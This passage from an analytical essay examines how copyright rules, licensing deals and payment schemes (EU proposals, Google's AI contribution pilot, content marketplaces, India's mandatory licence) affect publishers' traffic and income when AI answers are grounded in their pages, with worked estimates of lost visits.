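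His objection about search is weaker now that publishers can keep their pages out of both Gemini and AI Overviews without losing their search listings, but the problem of substitutes remains.

### The European Parliament's proposals

The European Parliament has been looking for a different approach. In December 2025 it published *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), which modelled four policies: an exception for AI without an opt-out, an exception with an opt-out, a market in which developers need permission, and statutory licensing. Under statutory licensing, developers could use any work but would pay a rate set by an independent authority.

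Peukert found that statutory licensing was best under most assumptions and that an exception with an opt-out, which is roughly what Article 4 provides now, was worst. Opt-outs reduce the material available to developers, and developers pay nothing for the works that remain, so creators have no added reason to produce new ones. He cites evidence that creators produce less after learning that AI companies train on their work.

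The study mainly concerns training, but part of its reasoning also applies to grounding. Peukert argues that policy should pay for the continued production of new, high-quality work rather than for existing work. Grounding depends even more directly on new work, because a system can't retrieve news that no one has reported. A royalty for training would not replace the advertising income that a news site loses when grounded answers keep readers away, unless the authority set the rate to account for those lost visits.

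In March 2026, Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI that dealt more directly with traffic. It asked the Commission to propose rules on transparency and payment for the works that AI companies use. It also called for news publishers to have control over the use of their work in training, including the right to refuse, and to be compensated where AI services divert their traffic and revenue. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose a law.

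### Who wants consent for what

In June 2026, Google published a paper defending AI training on public web data as fair use, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper*. Google called such training a "transformative, non-expressive use" and compared it to an art student walking through a gallery. It said publishers who objected could use opt-outs such as Google-Extended, and could send a takedown notice if an answer copied their work.

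The comparison to an art student in a gallery fits training better than grounding. The student looks at many paintings and can then make new ones, while a grounded system retrieves a particular page and reports its contents to someone who might otherwise have visited it. Google seems to recognise some difference, since the same paper mentions possible partnerships with sites that help keep its answers current. A takedown notice is also a poor remedy for an answer that one person has already read.

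Many publishers want AI companies to need permission for both training and retrieval. Digital Content Next, an American publishers' group, told Common Crawl that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". Public Knowledge quotes a witness at a 2024 US Senate hearing who asked Congress to declare that using publishers' content for the "training and output of AI models is not fair use". The publishers' best argument is that an opt-out makes owners act to protect their own property, often after it has been copied. But a rule broad enough to stop all grounding would come close to giving publishers ownership of facts.

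Others would leave training unrestricted but restrict answers that replace the original. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, argues that licensing could never supply enough text for training. By his estimate, The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) used to train Meta's Llama 3. He sees a plausible case for licences when a system quotes or closely paraphrases a page it has just retrieved, because the company knows which page it used and only a few pages are involved.

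Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns for open access to information, also regards training as fair use, and thinks publishers would do better to focus on infringing answers and on how companies obtained the articles. Szpunar's proposal is similar. It fits the evidence on traffic best, since the measured losses come from answers. But all of these proposals are limited, because most answers can keep readers on the results page without quoting or closely paraphrasing anyone.

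### What each rule would do to visits

The table uses the gardening site, which gets 370 visits from 10,000 searches and would get 500 without AI answers, to roughly estimate the effect of these rules. It assumes that Google removes any answer it may no longer show, that people then click as they did before, and that Google cannot write a lawful replacement.

| Rule, if fully enforced | Assumed effect on answers | Visits |
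|---|---|---|
| Training is lawful (the US rulings of June 2025) | None | 370 |
| Training is lawful unless a site opts out (the EU exception) | None | 370 |
| Answers may not reuse a page's recognisable expression (Szpunar's test, or a US ruling against close summaries) | One answer in ten disappears | 383 |
| Grounding needs permission (a US ruling against copying into the index) | Half the answers disappear | 435 |
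| Grounding needs permission | All the answers disappear | 500 |

The shares of answers that would disappear are guesses, and for lawn weeds one in ten is probably too high. Google could rewrite a close paraphrase as a plain list of facts without losing anything that matters to the user, so the site would gain almost nothing. A newspaper with distinctive reporting might gain more, especially if it has a paywall that a chatbot may not bypass, but other newspapers can repeat its facts and Google can retrieve their articles instead.

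Requiring permission for grounding would do much more, because it would apply to the copying rather than the wording of the answer. In the United States, such a requirement depends on claims like Dow Jones's about Perplexity's index. In the EU, Szpunar's test would not go so far, since it would allow a chatbot to retrieve open pages and report their facts.

A rule that required permission for all training could also have a large effect on traffic, which the table leaves out. If Sag is right that developers could not build the best models from licensed and public domain text alone, enforcing such a rule against existing models might remove both the models and AI Overviews. No US court has required permission for all training, and EU law allows training unless the owner objects. Even if the law required permission, Google could pay for it and keep the answers on the page, and publishers would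 get money instead of visits.

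## Payment for training and payment for retrieval

Some AI companies already pay publishers. In a training deal, the company pays a lump sum, or a fixed fee spread over several years, to train its models on the publisher's articles. In a grounding deal, it pays according to how its systems use the publisher's current pages to answer questions, so the income can continue for as long as people ask. Only grounding payments can rise as AI answers replace more visits to publishers' sites.

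### Named deals and their terms

Google has made deals for both training and retrieval. Its 2024 deal with Reddit gave it the site's content for training and is reportedly worth about $60 million a year, according to Axios' *Publishers shift AI ire to Google* (2025). PPC Land describes the deal as now expiring. Google's deal with the Associated Press, announced in January 2025, is for retrieval. It supplies a feed of current news to the Gemini app, and its price is secret.

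Digiday classes the New York Times' $20 million contract with Amazon and News Corp's $50 million contract as training deals. Its main example of a grounding deal is Gannett's with Perplexity. On 30 July 2025 Gannett, which owns USA Today, joined a programme in which Perplexity shares advertising revenue with publishers whose articles it uses in answers. The companies disclosed little about the payment terms, so outsiders can't work out how much USA Today earns per answer.

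Many deals cover both training and retrieval. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) describes a deal that lets OpenAI show News Corp's journalism in answers and use current and archived articles to "enhance its products", which probably includes training. Even the Reddit deal may be partly a payment for access. Sag points out that Reddit can't sue AI companies for infringing the copyright in its users' posts because it doesn't own that copyright, so reliable delivery of the posts is a large part of what it can sell.

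The 2026 deals are no easier to price. Meta's July agreement with the broadcaster Newsmax covers training Meta's search tools and answering users' searches on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026). *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports a multi-year agreement, but the companies have announced no price. *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) lists a report from the site DaarDaar that Google struck a secret €40 million deal with the Belgian newspaper group Mediahuis. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled a lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial deal, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). When one fee covers several uses, even a published total wouldn't show how much the AI company paid for retrieval.

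Training seems to be fading from AI licensing deals. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 of them, sees this happening, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, told Digiday that he often hears that the earlier training deals won't be renewed. He said a publisher that received $20 million would still not have saved its business five years later. Roger Lynch, then chief executive of Condé Nast, told Axios that he expected no renewals if publishers lost their copyright cases.

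### What Google says it will pay for

Google already distinguished between the two uses before the CMA imposed its rule. Roxanne Carter, its head of public policy for copyright, told UK lawmakers that Google did not need a licence to train on pages outside a paywall because, she argued, training is statistical analysis. She said it would pay for controlled access to material such as archives, data feeds and work whose owners had opted out of training. Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines* summarises this as paying for access but not for training.

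Carter also distinguished between AI answers that credit a source and those that don't. In Google's view, an answer with no brand, link or credit to a source doesn't attract copyright, so Google owes nothing for it, while an answer that names or links to a source might require payment. This is a poor incentive, since an AI company could avoid paying by leaving out the credit. AI Overviews do carry links, but Carter would not define them as a use Google should pay for.

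Google already pays for something close to retrieval in Europe, where the press publishers' right applies. Erickson, a Google vice-president, says in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* that the company pays more than 5,500 European publications for showing their content in Search, including in its generative AI features. Erickson also describes a News AI pilot with more than 200 publications, in which Google buys wider rights and special delivery of content. The Financial Times joined the pilot in February 2026, according to *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026).

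Google's News AI pilot blurs the company's distinction between accessing content and learning from it. In June 2026, The Information reported that Google was asking participating publishers for broad rights over their content, possibly including training. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* reported that publishers that stayed out would eventually lose the annual fee they receive for appearing in Google News, because Google planned to end that programme. A publisher might then have to allow training on its content to keep income it already had.

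Some of the new deals also prevent publishers from opting out of AI answers, Tobitt reports. This is partly a normal commercial term, because Google can't pay to ground answers in pages it isn't allowed to retrieve. But a publisher that signs can no longer credibly threaten to leave, which the UK rule was meant to let it do. If its traffic then falls faster than expected, it can't withdraw its pages until the contract allows it.

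### The AI contribution pilot

Google runs a separate scheme, the AI contribution pilot, for websites of all kinds. It pays a site when its content contributes "significantly" to an answer in the Gemini app, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google approached at least dozens of publishers, and that the scheme appealed more to small and medium-sized ones. Participants see a monthly sum in Search Console but no explanation of how Google calculated it. They can leave at any time.

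About 100 publishers take part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, quotes the payments it found:

| Publisher | Reported payment |
|---|---|
| One that joined early | More than $1 million a year |
| One that joined a few months earlier | $50,000 to $60,000 so far |
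| Some smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months |
| Several small and medium-sized sites | Less than 0.1 percent of their advertising revenue |

Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* that sites about anime and gaming, which have keen readers and fewer competitors, tend to earn more. This fits the idea that a site is worth more to Google when it is hard to replace.

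According to Google's help page, a page earns nothing if the system consults it only to confirm a fact or links to it after writing the answer. A gardening site could therefore appear as a source in an overview, lose the reader and receive no payment. Google alone decides whether a site contributed, and some participants told The Information that they had no idea how it made that decision.

### Marketplaces and the publishers they miss

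A publisher without a deal of its own can sell through an intermediary. More than a dozen companies now offer to block crawlers, sell access and divide the proceeds. They include Microsoft, Cloudflare and start-ups such as TollBit and ScalePost. Marketplaces generally keep 15 to 30 percent of what the AI company pays. ProRata, which runs its own answer engine, splits revenue evenly with publishers.

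There is no common pricing standard, and some companies charge for access while others charge for use, according to Digital Content Next (2026). This affects whether the payment tracks lost visits. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets a site charge a flat price per crawler request. Parallel, a start-up run by former Twitter head Parag Agrawal, instead tries to pay each source according to how much it contributed to the result, Fortune (2026) reports. That requires a disputable estimate of which sources mattered most.

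If an AI company stores one copy of a page and uses it in a thousand answers, a publisher paid per crawl earns one fee, though a thousand people may have seen an answer without visiting the page. Digiday reports that AI systems sometimes fetch the same article thousands of times a day, which would make crawl fees worth having, but Bannister warns that companies may learn to fetch it only once.

Unpaid copying also keeps prices down. The share of AI bots that bypassed sites' voluntary access restrictions rose from 3.3 to 12.9 percent in six months, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. Digiday considers this scraping the main argument against marketplaces, because few buyers will pay for content they can take for free.

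Radsch's *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) describes a three-tier market. A few famous publishers negotiate their own contracts, others use intermediaries, and most, including local newspapers and those writing in languages other than English, get nothing. Google's pilot is a partial exception because it reaches small sites, but the reported payments are too low to make much difference.

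Licensing deals don't protect publishers' traffic either. Publishers with deals at first received noticeably more clicks from AI tools than those without. By the last quarter of 2025 this advantage had almost disappeared, as click-through rates for publishers with deals fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. Publishers without deals still received fewer clicks, though their rates fell by a smaller proportion.

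### What one overview would have to pay

The experiment on AI Overviews gives a rough price for the lost visits. Each overview displaced 0.23 clicks. If a visit earns two cents in advertising, the loss from 1,000 overviews is:

1,000 × 0.23 × $0.02 = $4.60

Google would therefore have to pay the sources of those overviews $4.60 in total, or a little under half a cent per overview, for them to break even. If ten sources shared the money equally, each would get 46 cents. The total depends heavily on the value of a visit, for which the earlier estimates give a wide range:

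| Value of a visit | Loss per 1,000 overviews |
|---|---|
| 1.4 cents (advertising, low estimate) | $3.22 |
| 2 cents (the assumption above) | $4.60 |
| 4.7 cents (advertising, high estimate) | $10.81 |
| 6 to 8 cents (all income, average news site) | $13.80 to $18.40 |
| 12 to 14 cents (all income, sites for subscribers only) | $27.60 to $32.20 |

A marketplace's cut raises the price. For publishers to receive $4.60, the AI company would have to pay $5.41 if the marketplace keeps 15 percent, $6.57 if it keeps 30 percent and $9.20 if it keeps half.

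None of the deals above has a published rate per answer, but the payments from Google's pilot allow a rough comparison. Take the example site that gets 84,200 visits a month from Google and loses $317 a month to overviews. If Google supplies a quarter of its visits and its other visits earn just as much, its advertising revenue is about $6,700 a month. A payment of 0.1 percent of that revenue would be $6.70, or about 2 percent of the loss. The publisher that earns $1 million a year receives as much as 50 million visits would bring in at two cents each. Whether that covers its losses depends on how many visits it had, which can't be checked because The Information's sources did not name the publisher.

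A large fixed fee can do better. The average newspaper in Zhao and Berman's core sample had 5.7 million visits a day, or about 2.1 billion a year. Suppose a third of them come from Google, and overviews have already removed 16 percent of what Google would have sent. The newspaper has then lost about 130 million visits a year, worth $2.6 million in advertising. If the New York Times' $20 million from Amazon is a yearly fee, a payment of that size would cover the loss more than seven times. If visits are worth 12 to 14 cents each, as at subscriber-only newspapers, the loss is $16 million to $18 million and the fee barely covers it.

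Such a fee wouldn't rise if Google put overviews on twice as many searches. It would also come from Amazon, even though Google displaced the clicks. So far, the large sums have come from companies that need publishers' goodwill. Google, which supplies most of the visits, has been more cautious about paying.

The $4.60 covers only advertising, not the subscriptions, reader data and brand recognition that visits also bring. It also doesn't show which sites bear the loss. The top-ranked site loses the most clicks and might not be cited at all, while some cited sites rank too low to have had many clicks to lose. Paying sites for their contribution could therefore compensate the wrong ones even if the total were right.

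### India's mandatory licence

A government could require every developer to pay instead of leaving payment to negotiation. In December 2025, a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had obtained lawfully, and its owner could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a royalty based on their revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A single organisation would collect and distribute the royalties.

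Unlike the market, the plan would reach publishers that no AI company has any reason to negotiate with. But it ties payment to training, so it would not change any term in the visit equation, and the gardening site would still get 370 visits a month instead of 500.

Whether the royalty made up for those 130 visits would depend partly on luck. Suppose developers owed $200 million a year, and the collecting body divided it among publishers in proportion to the length of their text. Suppose also that the text totaled 15 trillion tokens, as much as Llama 3 was trained on. A gardening site with 200 pages of 1,000 words has about 270,000 tokens, so it would receive $3.60 a year. Its lost visits are worth $31 a year at two cents each. If the royalty were ten times as large, the site would get $36 and come out slightly ahead. But if Google then showed an overview on every lawn search instead of 65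 percent of them, the loss would rise to $48, and the site would still get $36 unless Google's revenue grew.

The division by length is an assumption, and a collecting body could choose a rule that favours news or widely read sites. Any rule would face Sag's objection to collective licensing for training, which he compares to a tax. He argues that payments can't follow use as they do in music, because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's output.

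The Open Markets Institute's proposals would tie payment more closely to answers by combining a legal duty to pay with systems that detect when an answer relies on particular sources and distribute money accordingly. This is technically much easier for grounding than for training, because a grounded system already has a list of the pages it retrieved. Radsch would also let publishers leave the statutory scheme and negotiate for themselves, which the Indian plan would not allow for training.

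### Two prices, and dependence on the payer

Zhu argues that AI companies should buy access for search and for training separately, so that prices and terms can vary by use. The figures above support this. Each time a grounded answer appears, it harms identifiable sites, and a price per answer can grow with that harm. One site contributes almost nothing to training, and nobody can measure its contribution. A publisher might reasonably sell its archive once for a fixed sum and charge continuously for current reporting. A single fee for both makes it hard to tell whether the publisher got a fair price for either.

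Radsch disagrees because she regards training and retrieval as layers of the same product: a system that retrieves an article needs a trained model to turn it into an answer. If publishers charge only for retrieval, she argues, they give away their contribution to the model. This is a good argument against setting the price of training at zero, but it doesn't rule out separate prices for training and retrieval. In practice, AI companies might agree to separate prices and then refuse to pay for training, which is already Google's position on pages outside a paywall.

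Her other objection applies to both kinds of payment. The companies whose answers reduce publishers' visits also run the payment schemes that replace the lost income, so each fall in traffic makes a publisher more reliant on them. She calls this a "double bind". For example, one executive participating in Google's pilot told The Information that Google seemed to be testing a deal in which it uses publishers' work and decides for itself what the work is worth. Other publishers hope to learn what content is valuable to Google's AI and adapt their articles accordingly.

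Publishers already depended on Google for visits before they licensed their content. But a visitor can subscribe, or bookmark the site and come back without Google, and a publisher can sell the advertising space to many buyers. A payment from Google brings only money, and the planned end of the Google News fees shows how easily the company can change its terms. A publisher that can still withdraw its pages has some protection against such changes, so the clauses that forbid opting out hurt publishers even when the fee is generous.
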